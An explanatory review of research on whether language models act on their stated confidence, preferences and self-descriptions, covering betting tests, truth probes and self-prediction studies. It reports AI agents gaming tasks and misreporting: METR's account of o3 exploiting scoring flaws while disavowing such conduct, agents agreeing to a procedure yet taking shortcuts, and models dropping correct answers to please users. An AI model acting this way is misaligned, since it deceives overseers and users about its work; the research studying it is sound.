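A bet can reveal a belief because the best bet depends on how likely an event is. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) first tested whether seven models could bet sensibly when they knew the probability. Each model had $100 to bet on a fair coin, at odds that implied only a 25 per cent chance of heads. A dollar bet on heads would win three dollars or lose one, so its expected profit was 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 = $1. A bettor maximising expected profit should bet all $100 on heads. A bettor with logarithmic utility, who values an extra dollar less the more she has, should bet about $33. GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models made exactly the right bets in every version of this test, and only Gemma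 2 9B ever chose the wrong side.

Pal and colleagues then used questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. They measured how likely each model thought an event was, showed it the market's odds and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model bet on the side favoured by its own estimate in more than 79 per cent of cases, and the GPT models bet against their estimates more than half the time. The bets weren't random, because each model mostly picked the same side whether the prompt specified ordinary or logarithmic utility.

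The models may have revised their estimates after seeing the market's odds. Suppose a model estimates that an event is 70 per cent likely and then sees that the market's estimate is 40 per cent. It may reasonably lower its own estimate, but it should still bet on the event if the new estimate is above 40 per cent. If it adopts the market's estimate, neither bet is better and it may choose either. Deference to the market could therefore explain many of the mismatches, but it poorly explains why the GPT models bet against their own estimates more than half the time.

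Pal and colleagues also gave the models trivia questions, such as which drink Pope Clement VIII recognised as Christian, and let them use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. Models may differ in what they count as unsure, so consistency meant only that a model searched less often when it was more confident. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfectly consistent, most models scored above zero but well below 1. Mistral Small scored about zero when it stated its confidence in words.

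In another experiment, the models answered a question and were then told that their answer was wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most likely to defend the answers they were confident in and give up the others, while the Gemini models did no better than much smaller models. A model that changes its answer may be treating the objection as evidence, or it may only be trying to please the user, so this experiment is a weaker test of belief than the other two.

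A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the things it calls 70 per cent likely turn out to be true. Calibration correlated only weakly with whether models acted on their confidence (0.17 on average). Skill at the task correlated more strongly (0.51). Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between confidence and action. Their ways of measuring confidence may miss the estimate that a model acts on, or the model may have no fixed estimate. They think both explanations are probably partly true.

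Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models a choice between answering a question and declining to answer. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer cost λ points and declining scored zero. If a model has confidence c in its answer, its expected score for answering is c − λ(1 − c), which is at least zero when

c ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is at least 50 per cent confident. The threshold rises to about 91 per cent for a penalty of 10 and about 99 per cent for a penalty of 100.

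The models went on answering nearly every question as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On the hardest set, Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67 per cent at penalties of 10 or more, but made the choice that its confidence called for only 26 per cent of the time. The best model did so 62 per cent of the time and the worst 12 per cent. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. They would have scored much higher if a simple program had applied the formula to their reported confidence. GPT-5-nano's average score, divided by the size of the penalty, would have risen from −0.69 to almost zero.

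These results show that the models didn't act on the payoffs in the prompt, but they are weak evidence of what the models believed. A model with a strong enough tendency to answer would do so at any level of confidence. The models may also have failed to work out the threshold, which testers could check by telling them how likely their answers were to be right. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) makes a related comparison between models' estimates of their own success and their decisions to accept or decline a task.

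### Testing a stated probability without assuming a goal

The experiments on betting and declining to answer assume that the model has the goal its prompt gives it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test that doesn't require the tester to know the model's goal. They asked models how likely a patient was to have a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. They also had data on which patients had the condition.

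If the stated probability is the model's belief, it should reflect all the information about whether the patient is ill that the model uses in its choice. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30 per cent probability of being ill, and 30 of them are. The model diagnoses 40 patients as ill, and 18 of those (45 per cent) are ill, compared with 12 of the other 60 (20 per cent). The stated probability is accurate for the group, but the model's choices used information that the stated probability left out.

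As the probability rises, the model should also move towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. So with only two actions, a higher probability must never make the model less likely to choose the one that suits an ill patient.

Yamin and colleagues derive both conditions from a general picture of a nearly rational agent. The agent chooses each action a with a probability q(a), and these probabilities maximise

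Σₐ q(a) Σ_θ P(θ | x) u(a, θ) − C(q)

Here x is what the agent knows about the patient, θ is whether the patient is ill, P is the agent's belief, and u is the value of an action in each case. The term C allows for some randomness, so the agent needn't always take the best action. The value u may depend on whether the patient is ill, but not directly on x. Otherwise a tester could explain any pattern of choices by saying the agent likes to diagnose patients of a certain kind. Yamin and colleagues prove that choices that meet both conditions are indistinguishable from those of some agent of roughly this kind who believes the stated probabilities.

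One study tested GPT-5 at low and high levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. In all 16 combinations of model setup and task, the model's choice carried some information about the patient that its stated probability did not, though often only a little. Using the choice as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5 or 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. In nine combinations, the choices clearly changed with the stated probability as the theory requires. Only Llama 4 Scout's choices about feverish children clearly violated that requirement.

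A model can pass both tests even if its probabilities are inconsistent with each other. If a quarter of patients smoke, and the risk of a disease is 40 per cent for smokers and 20 per cent for everyone else, the overall risk must be 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 20 = 25 per cent. The models often broke this kind of rule, and those whose choices best matched their stated probabilities did not reliably break it less. Passing the tests also doesn't prove that a model holds the belief it reports, because a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could choose its actions to match a false report.

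### One belief behind sixteen responses

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three domains to infer a model's beliefs from many responses at once. In the first, nine models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease. The second consisted of unfinished games of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to work out which of them is a werewolf. In the third, the models predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

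Each model responded to 16 prompts about every case. One asked for a probability as a number, two asked for it on a five-step scale, and the other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of those 13 specified when to act by giving a probability threshold, stating how much worse one mistake was than the other, or offering a bet. The three forms set the same thresholds. A bet that gains r points or loses 1 is worth taking when the probability is above 1/(r + 1), and the same threshold applies to screening if missing a case of the disease is r times as bad as a needless screening. With r set to 2, 4, 9 and 19, the thresholds were 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

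The hypothesis is that a single number z, the model's degree of belief in the event, lies behind all 16 responses to a case. For each decision, the chance that the model says yes (a = 1) depends on z by the rule

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

where logit(z) is log(z/(1 − z)), the logarithm of the odds. Each prompt has its own α and β, which stay the same from case to case, while z differs between cases. Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. They treat the probability that the model states as a noisy reading of z.

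After estimating α and β from some of the cases, the researchers inferred z for new cases from the three questions about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about probability. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. The predictions did not improve when the researchers allowed two numbers for each case instead of one, or a more flexible curve.

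For the best models, the stated probability alone recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive performance above chance. Predictions for these models also remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder left a whole domain or form of prompt out of the data they used to estimate the rule. For example, an observer who had seen a model respond only to thresholds and costs could still predict how it would bet.

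A model can be predictable in this way and still seem to contradict itself. Suppose a bet gains 4 points if a patient has kidney disease and loses 1 if she doesn't. The model always accepts the bet when its estimate of the chance of disease is above 40 per cent and always refuses when it is below, so its estimate predicts every choice. But the bet breaks even at 20 per cent. If the model reports a 30 per cent chance and refuses, it looks incoherent, because it turns down an expected gain of 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points. It might dislike the risk of losing or misjudge the odds, but neither would mean that it has no belief about the patient.

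The rule for z can describe such a model. The model has a one-half chance of accepting the bet when logit(z) = −α/β, so a threshold of 40 per cent means α = −β · logit(0.4), or about 0.41β. If β is 4, the model accepts the bet about 2 per cent of the time when z is 0.2, 15 per cent when z is 0.3 and 84 per cent when z is 0.5. A larger β brings its behaviour closer to a strict cut-off at 40 per cent.

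Smolin and Wilder found thresholds of this kind in weaker models, which often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the decision as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined in this way, came closest to the thresholds in its instructions and showed little sign of such effects.

All 16 prompts name the event and ask the model to reason before it responds. A model could write down an estimate each time and choose accordingly, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would rely on the same belief if it had to respond without reasoning first, or if the disease came up in a story. The scores also leave out cases where a model didn't give every response in the required format, which removed 37 per cent of the Werewolf games for Llama 3.1 70B.

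### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Pal and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, compared each choice with the best one for the payoffs in the prompt. Smolin and Wilder asked whether one number could predict the choices, whatever threshold the model used. If the model that bets only above 40 per cent had estimates spread evenly from 0 to 100, it would choose wrongly in a fifth of cases, but an observer who knew its threshold could still predict all of its choices.

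Unusual thresholds can't account for everything Pal and colleagues found. An unusual threshold might make a model too cautious or too bold, but a model that reliably bet against its own estimates would have a negative β. Smolin and Wilder's model of belief doesn't allow a negative β, so it would predict such bets badly. Fitting their rule to the Metaculus bets would show how many of the mismatches come from unusual thresholds.

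The tasks also differed. A model could infer other forecasters' views from the odds on Metaculus, but it could not infer whether a patient was ill from a bet of 4 points against 1. Wang and colleagues asked models to decline questions, which the models' training may have discouraged. At the higher penalties, a model had to be more than 90 per cent confident to answer. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, no threshold was above a third, and either choice was an ordinary response.

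Asking for reasoning may also have mattered. When Pal and colleagues had three of their smaller models state a confidence along with the answer, the models' reactions to a challenge matched their confidence more closely. The improvement was 0.19 on the scale from −1 to 1 when the researchers measured confidence by sampling many answers, but only 0.01 when they used token probabilities.

More capable models seem more consistent. The strongest models that Pal and colleagues tested were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yamin and colleagues found fairly small gaps in GPT-5, and Smolin and Wilder got their best results from even newer models. But Wang and colleagues found the same failure to decline in Gemini 3 Flash, which is newer than GPT-5, so a more capable model won't necessarily act on its confidence in every task.

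The tests of confidence concern particular events, such as whether a patient is ill, not general theories. To test whether a model relies on Newton's third law, researchers could use a similar method, describing many collisions between heavy and light vehicles and asking the model to choose a force sensor for each bumper. By the third law, the two sensors in a collision need the same range. If a model recited the law but kept choosing a sensor with a higher range for the heavier vehicle, however the researchers worded the task, it would be relying on a different theory from the one it endorsed.

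## Tests of what models say about their own behaviour

A model can also endorse a theory about itself. If a user asks whether it would give up a correct answer just because someone disagreed, it will often reply that it never would. It could have learned this reply from writing about AI assistants in its training text. Because assistants resemble one another, the reply might be accurate even if it doesn't depend on anything specific to that model. People may do something similar when they explain behaviour whose cause they don't know, as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects did.

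To find out whether a model's self-description is about that model, researchers have to compare it with the model's behaviour and with predictions made without using the model's view of itself.

### Predicting one's own rates

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made both comparisons using nine behavioural evaluations. Three use multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They measure how often a model answers correctly, how often it abandons a correct answer when a user insists on another, and how often it picks an option it believes is wrong because that option earns more points. A fourth measures whether a model's decisions about loans, jobs and parole depend on a person's age, sex or race. A fifth measures how often a model under pressure asserts something it treats as false when asked neutrally.

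In the other four evaluations, the model acts as an agent, using tools to carry out a task over many steps. In one, it has access to a forbidden tool that works no better than a permitted one. Two simulate an airline where an insistent customer demands something against policy, and count how often the agent gives in and how often it passes the customer to a human. In the last, the model is placed in fictional scenarios where it can blackmail someone, leak documents or let someone die.

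Blandfort and Pawar tested six small and medium-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each frontier model with and without reasoning and treated the two settings as separate models, for a total of twelve.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the one that measures how often a model abandons correct answers, each exam subject is a condition. The researchers described the situation to the model and asked in how many cases out of 100 it would change its answer. They then calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across conditions. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores 0.

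Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would abandon 0 per cent of its correct answers in every subject when a user objected. It did abandon some, at rates that varied by subject. When the researchers showed it the exact questions and the user's objections, its predictions varied, but their correlation with its behaviour was only 0.20. Predictions based on the other models' average rate in each subject alone would have had a correlation of 0.37.

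The table gives the average results across models and evaluations.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's measured rates |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given its own rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model's prediction, given the same record | 0.28 |
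| Its answer about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact items, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

### What the controls remove

A model given only a description of an evaluation may imagine situations that differ from the real ones. Showing it the exact items removes most of this ambiguity, and the correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.24. Blandfort and Pawar then kept the items but asked what capable AI agents in general would do. If a model had been drawing on knowledge of its own tendencies, its predictions should have become worse. They were about as good, with a correlation of 0.28, and the small difference could easily be chance.

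The situation still addressed the model as "you", so the model might have imagined its own response and reported that as the response of AI agents in general. The researchers so rewrote the surrounding text in the third person and left only the test items unchanged. The six smaller models then scored 0.37 when asked about themselves and 0.38 when asked about AI agents in general.

The average of other models' answers about themselves, which excludes the target model's testimony, reached 0.35. Part of its lead may come from averaging, which tends to cancel errors peculiar to individual models. Comparing models one at a time is fairer. When Blandfort and Pawar did this, a model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models, so asking a different model about itself would have been almost as informative.

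Seeing records of their past behaviour didn't give models an advantage in predicting themselves either. Given a model's measured rates in some conditions, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the remaining rates better than the model itself did (0.28 against 0.19). This may be because Claude Sonnet 4 is better at reading such records, so the researchers also gave each of the six smaller models its own record and those of the other five. These models predicted their own behaviour no better than one another's.

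The average behaviour of other models is a different kind of control. It requires someone to have tested those models already, and a model could know something about itself without beating it. Its main use is to show how much of a model's behaviour is its own. Let *r* be the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the others, and *c* the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. The share of reliable variation specific to the model is then roughly

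1 − (*r*/*c*)²

If *r* were 0.6 and *c* were 0.9, the share would be about 56 per cent. For exam accuracy it was only about 4 per cent, because models mostly do badly on the same subjects, so there was little self-knowledge to test. For the airline's policy it was about 97 per cent, but the model was given only the start of a long conversation, and its poor predictions might be due to the difficulty of forecasting the rest.

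Demographic bias gives a clearer test, because about three quarters of the reliable variation was specific to the model and the model saw each item in full. Its answers about itself and about AI agents in general each scored 0.26.

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, not a model of themselves. Models gave stable answers about their own behaviour when asked repeatedly, and each model's answers fitted other models nearly as well as the model that gave them. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learned the theory from text about AI assistants, since nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. This is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it because they didn't vary the training text.

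The results are also consistent with a little self-knowledge. When a model had seen the items, its answers about itself still gave some information about its behaviour after adjusting for the average behaviour of other models (correlation 0.12, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). That information may have come from self-knowledge, or from features of the items that the other models' average did not reflect.

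A model's tendencies may also be too tied to particular situations for a general description to capture them. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios from the same descriptions and observed how each model behaved in them. This behaviour also predicted the measured rates poorly, with an average correlation of 0.14, although the correlation reached 0.56 for the scenarios about blackmail, leaking and letting someone die. It is less surprising that what a model says about itself predicts its behaviour poorly if its behaviour in similar scenarios does too.

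Frontier models' direct self-reports were no more accurate than smaller models' on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison. The difference was 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible. Blandfort and Pawar recorded thirteen predictions before scoring the final data. Nine held as stated, one held in part, and three failed. One of the failed predictions was that the data would rule out more than a very small advantage for frontier models.

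### A bias in the model's favour

Asking about "you" did change the rates models gave. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that had only a description gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they had the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models with only a description gave rates 7 points higher for themselves, so they were not just giving lower numbers whenever the question was about them.

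A model asked "Would you?" may state a policy when the researcher wants a forecast. A person who says "I would never lie to you" is usually making a commitment, not estimating a frequency. Blandfort and Pawar varied only whether the question was about the model itself or a typical AI assistant. The smaller models answered exactly zero 72 per cent of the time about themselves and 49 per cent about a typical assistant. The models' written explanations fitted this reading, since those about themselves tended to state what the model would not do, while the general ones discussed how assistants trained in the usual way tend to react to a confident user.

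Models might also know their tendencies and hide them. To test this, the researchers borrowed a method from surveys on sensitive subjects. They gave a model a list of behaviours and asked only how many it would engage in, so it never had to admit to a particular one. They then compared the totals for lists with and without a given behaviour to work out how often the model predicted it would engage in that behaviour. These predicted rates had an average correlation of zero with what the smaller models did on four evaluations, so the method revealed no hidden self-knowledge.

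The wording of a question affects what a model predicts about its own behaviour, and a fuller description of the evaluation can make the prediction more flattering. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would take the tempting option on exam questions 75 per cent of the time on average. When the description specified that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points, its prediction fell to zero.

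Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI agents in general because those answers understate harmful behaviour less, but the answers were not typically closer to the truth. With only a description, the average error was 27 percentage points for answers about agents in general and 25 for answers about the model itself. On the exam questions with a tempting wrong option, the general answers were 31 points too high on average, while the self-reports were 2 points too low. Asking about agents in general removes much of the downward bias, but partly by adding overestimates.

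### Models that predict themselves better than others do

The best-known evidence for self-knowledge in language models comes from *Looking Inward* (2024), which trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second to predict the first model's behaviour. Both learned from records of what the first model had done. If those records were all that either could use, the first model should have had no consistent advantage. But every model tested predicted itself more accurately than another model did. The study trained pairs in both directions, such as GPT-4o predicting Llama 70B and the reverse, to check that the better predictor wasn't just the more capable model.

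This design includes an outsider, which is one of the controls that a simple self-report lacks. But the outsider may have been too weak. Blandfort and Pawar argue that a model trained on a limited set of examples is easier to beat than the measured behaviour of many other models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another challenge, from researchers who found that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves. A model is most similar to itself, and self-prediction had no further advantage once the researchers accounted for this. The paper accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to a model's access to its own learned concepts. It adds that these results don't show that a model is aware of how it produces its answers.

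*Looking Inward* also tested a narrower ability, predicting some property of the model's own next response, such as its second word. A person can often tell which word she is about to say without knowing how often she interrupts people. To see whether models can also have one ability without the other, Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models in the same way, using 30,000 examples of the prediction task. On new prompts, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 46 to 74 per cent, and that of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 34 to 70 per cent. But the correlation between the models' self-reports and their measured rates of behaviour hardly changed in Llama, from 0.18 to 0.19, and rose only from 0.13 to 0.20 in Qwen.

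Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis to explain this. When a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about the response it will give, and fine-tuning only has to connect that information to the answer. The rate at which it would do something across many situations isn't present in any one of these computations, so a model would have to learn it as a separate fact. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on such rates directly, the models got better at predicting their own behaviour in cases like the training examples, but the gains didn't extend broadly to other evaluations. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their answers partly described their behaviour before it.

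### Stated preferences and later choices

Other researchers ask a model what it values and then observe what it chooses. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses the distinction in economics between stated preferences, which are what people say they prefer, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices imply. It treats the principles a model gives in reply to general questions as its stated preferences, and its pattern of decisions in detailed scenarios as its revealed preferences.

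Scenarios need careful design because the model may answer as a character other than the assistant. Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, objects to prompts in *Alignment Revisited* that tell the model it is Peter, an attractive man who earns $80,000 a year. If the model then makes a choice that conflicts with the assistant's stated principles, the choice and the principles may belong to different personas. Nottingham also objects to treating a forced choice of pronoun for a nurse or an engineer as gender bias. *Mind the Gap* (2026), on which Nottingham worked, examines how the way a model is questioned affects the size of the gap between its stated and revealed preferences.

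The strongest evidence that stated preferences predict behaviour comes from *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers had five models choose between pairs of 72 possible recipients of donations, and turned the choices into a ranking. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give money to, and the models had to begin their replies with a statement of compliance. Their advice closely followed their preferences, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When the researchers dropped the compliance requirement, the models refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked lower, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.

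Preferences had much less effect on how well the models worked. Slama and colleagues told them that correct answers to reading-comprehension questions would help the user win money for a given recipient. Two of the five models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no clear difference. Even in the model with the strongest effect, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred recipients. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks with tools, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one. They suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh the preferences, or that the preferences may be only associations that do little to guide action.

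Slama and colleagues used separate conversations, so the stated preferences couldn't have prompted the matching advice. But they did not test whether another model's preferences would have predicted the advice equally well. According to Blandfort and Pawar, earlier studies on both sides of the debate about stated values lack such a baseline. A baseline might have made a large difference in Slama and colleagues' study, because different models can have much the same preferences. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* found this when models chose between outcomes such as saving different numbers of lives.

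Without this control, the study can't show that a model has special knowledge of itself, but it can still show that the preferences a model states when asked directly also guide its advice. A preference shared by every model could still influence what each one does, even though it wouldn't help an observer tell them apart. A model that says it prefers one charity to another may also be making the same kind of choice it makes when giving advice, rather than predicting its own behaviour. Its answer would then predict its advice without depending on a theory of AI assistants.

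A preference might still fail to motivate a model when no one is asking for its opinion. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that a single ranking of outcomes for each model and topic predicted about 94 per cent of new choices between pairs, averaged over seven models and four topics. Yet those preferences failed to act as incentives when the researchers looked for them in the models' behaviour, much as a person might rank holidays consistently but not work an extra hour to pay for the better one. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes a similar test, which entered models in a competition and checked whether the outcomes they preferred worked as incentives.

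Games allow a closer comparison, because the payoffs are explicit. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions and used those preferences to predict the outcomes of games. It compared only the final rounds, where a player has no later moves to plan for, so a failure to think ahead couldn't explain a mismatch. The predicted and actual outcomes differed most consistently in how much money the model itself received. The effect of the mismatch on the partner's payoff and on the environment depended on the game and the model.

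### Promises and disavowals

A promise also describes what a model will do, and it usually concerns one specific action in the same conversation. Shin (2026) told AI agents to open a set of files one at a time, without using scripts or other agents, then compared what they said with the log of the tools they used. *The Compliance Gap* defines the gap as the share of sessions in which a model agreed to the procedure minus the share in which it followed the procedure. Shin likens this gap to the difference between espoused theory and theory-in-use.

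Under the default instructions, none of the six models followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to follow it all ten times and took a shortcut every time. When Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible, compliance rose to about 75 per cent, so in most sessions the models were able to do what they had agreed to do. Compliance also depended heavily on the task, at 97 per cent for instructions to keep an audit trail and 4 per cent for instructions to mask personal data.

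If a model agrees whether or not it is going to comply, an observer can't learn from its agreement what it will do. Shin makes the stronger claims that a gap between what a model says and what it does is inevitable when training rewards text and behaviour isn't observed, and that nobody can detect this gap from text alone. The second claim rests on a theorem implying that an observer can't get more information about an agent's conduct from a text than the text contains, but some texts may contain quite a lot, for instance when an agent mentions the shortcut it took.

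Agents also sometimes disown what they have just done. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes tests in which agents got high scores by exploiting flaws in a programming task or its scoring, without doing what the task was meant to measure. METR found that models can explain why such conduct is undesirable and claim they would never do it. After OpenAI's o3 produced such a plan, METR asked it whether the plan matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

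On some other tasks, o3 consistently judged that the user wanted similar conduct. In those cases it may have misunderstood the task or regarded it as a game in which unusual solutions were allowed. METR found the conduct in only 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set. A model that said it would never do this would be right almost all the time on the first set and always wrong on that one task. An overall average might hide this failure, but Blandfort and Pawar's method would expose it, because it scores predictions by whether they identify the conditions in which a behaviour is common.

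METR asked its question after o3 had written its plan, so o3 might have considered the user's intention only when someone brought it up. METR therefore tried adding instructions at the start of one task. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference, and it still planned to exploit the scoring in most runs.

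## Evidence from a model's internal states

METR could check o3's disavowal against its plan because o3 had written the plan down. When a model answers without writing out its reasoning, there is no such record, but researchers can still look for evidence in its activations, the numbers it computes as it produces the answer.

### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a small program, separate from the model, that uses only the model's activations to estimate whether the model treats a statement as true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan whether a person believes the claim she is thinking about.

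To build a probe, researchers first collect statements they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain". *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) instead uses answers to questions, with 800 examples from each of three sets of general-knowledge and science questions. Half the answers were correct, and GPT-4-turbo wrote the wrong ones.

The researchers then run each statement through the model and record the model's activations. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which uses the previous layer's activations to compute new ones for every token. Researchers usually pick one layer and take the activations for the last token of the statement, because these can reflect the whole statement. These activations form a list of numbers, h, which may be thousands long.

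Next, the researchers fit a logistic classifier, which turns the list into a probability that the statement is true:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w contains one weight for each activation, w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probability is high for the true statements and low for the false ones.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, and training produced the weights w = (2, −1) and the constant b = −0.5. If "Paris is in France" gives the activations h = (1.5, 0.5), then w·h + b is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and the probability is 0.88. If "Paris is in Spain" gives (0.2, 0.9), then w·h + b is 0.4 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −1, and the probability is 0.27. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probability depends only on how far h lies along that direction.

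Finally, the researchers test the probe on new topics, because a probe trained only on statements about cities may detect something specific to cities instead of truth. The usual score is again concordance. Here it is the share of pairs of one true and one false statement in which the probe gives the true one the higher probability, so guessing would score about 0.5.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

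A probe adds to the evidence from behaviour because it can classify a statement as false while the model asserts it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared probes with methods that use only a model's output, such as the probability the model gives to its own answer being true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the output methods scored between 0.44 and 0.64 at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94. On three sets of ordinary questions, the output methods did about as well as the probes for one model. The probes' advantage was therefore largely confined to cases where a model confidently repeats a common error.

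*The Confidence Manifold* holds that the model's output reflects what it believes and that the probe detects whether the belief is correct. On this interpretation, the result doesn't show that the model knew its answer was wrong. Part of the probe's success may also come from its training, since a classifier could learn from human-supplied labels what popular misconceptions tend to look like inside a model, even if the model never treats them as false. A method that uses no labels did worse on the same questions, scoring between 0.54 and 0.85.

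In Yang and Jia's experiments, the activations mostly agreed with the model's wrong answers. They asked three small models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and kept the wrong answers that a model could have corrected. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton but give a different birthplace when asked separately where she was born. They then let the model continue writing after its wrong answer to see whether it would take the answer back. No model took back more than about a quarter of its wrong answers.

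A model might stand by a wrong answer because it treats the answer as false but doesn't admit it, or because it treats the answer as true at that moment. Results from Yang and Jia's probe supported the second explanation. The probe's scores were poor at predicting whether an answer was correct, but much better at predicting whether the model would take it back. When a model stood by a wrong answer, the probe tended to classify that answer as right. The models had information that contradicted their answers but didn't use it. David Lewis similarly held three beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway that were inconsistent with each other.

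### What else a probe might track

True statements differ from false ones in ways other than truth. They are usually more likely to appear in text, they fit better with the surrounding text, and more people accept them. A probe could learn any of these properties instead of truth and still classify its test statements well.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its probes may track likelihood or coherence. It also tested whether the truth probe was simply detecting claims that were once widely accepted, by comparing false claims that people in some past era believed with claims that were false by that era's standards too. The direction that separated these two groups was almost at right angles to the direction of the truth probe, so the probe was not simply detecting past acceptance. Yang and Jia ruled out another explanation, the model's uncertainty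 about its answer, by showing that this uncertainty predicted retraction much less well than their probe did.

Neither result fully rules out likelihood as the explanation. A stricter test would be to train a probe on ordinary facts, where the true statement is usually also the familiar one, and then try it on popular misconceptions, where the familiar statement is false. A probe that tracked familiarity would classify the misconceptions as true. But a good probe of the model's beliefs would also classify a misconception as true if the model had absorbed it, so the researchers would first have to find out which misconceptions the model relied on in other tasks.

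A probe's scores can also shift with the setting. *When Role-playing* applied a probe trained on plain text to statements in a chat. The direction w still worked, but the scores moved by a constant amount, so b was no longer right. A score of 0.27 in a conversation therefore doesn't show by itself that the model treats a statement as false. Researchers have to compare it with the scores of other statements in the same kind of conversation.

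Early probes had trouble with negation. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements and reported high accuracy, but their statements didn't include negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needed no labels. They trained a classifier to give a statement and its negation probabilities that added up to about one, without always giving both a probability of one half.

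Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, tested both methods and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways. When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's method fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about as good as guessing. The method failed even when they also trained the probes on other negated sentences. A probe that had learned to detect a strong association between "Paris" and "capital of France" would make this mistake, because the association is just as strong in "Paris is not the capital of France".

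Herrmann and Levinstein cite later work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark in which the direction that separated true from false statements about cities changed when the statements were negated. They take this as weak evidence that models have no single representation of truth. Marks and Tegmark also found that probes for more complicated sentences worked better at later layers. A model may have to evaluate "Paris is in France" and "Toronto is in Canada" separately before it can evaluate the two joined by "and". A probe fixed at one layer could then fail on the longer sentence because the model had not finished processing it by that layer.

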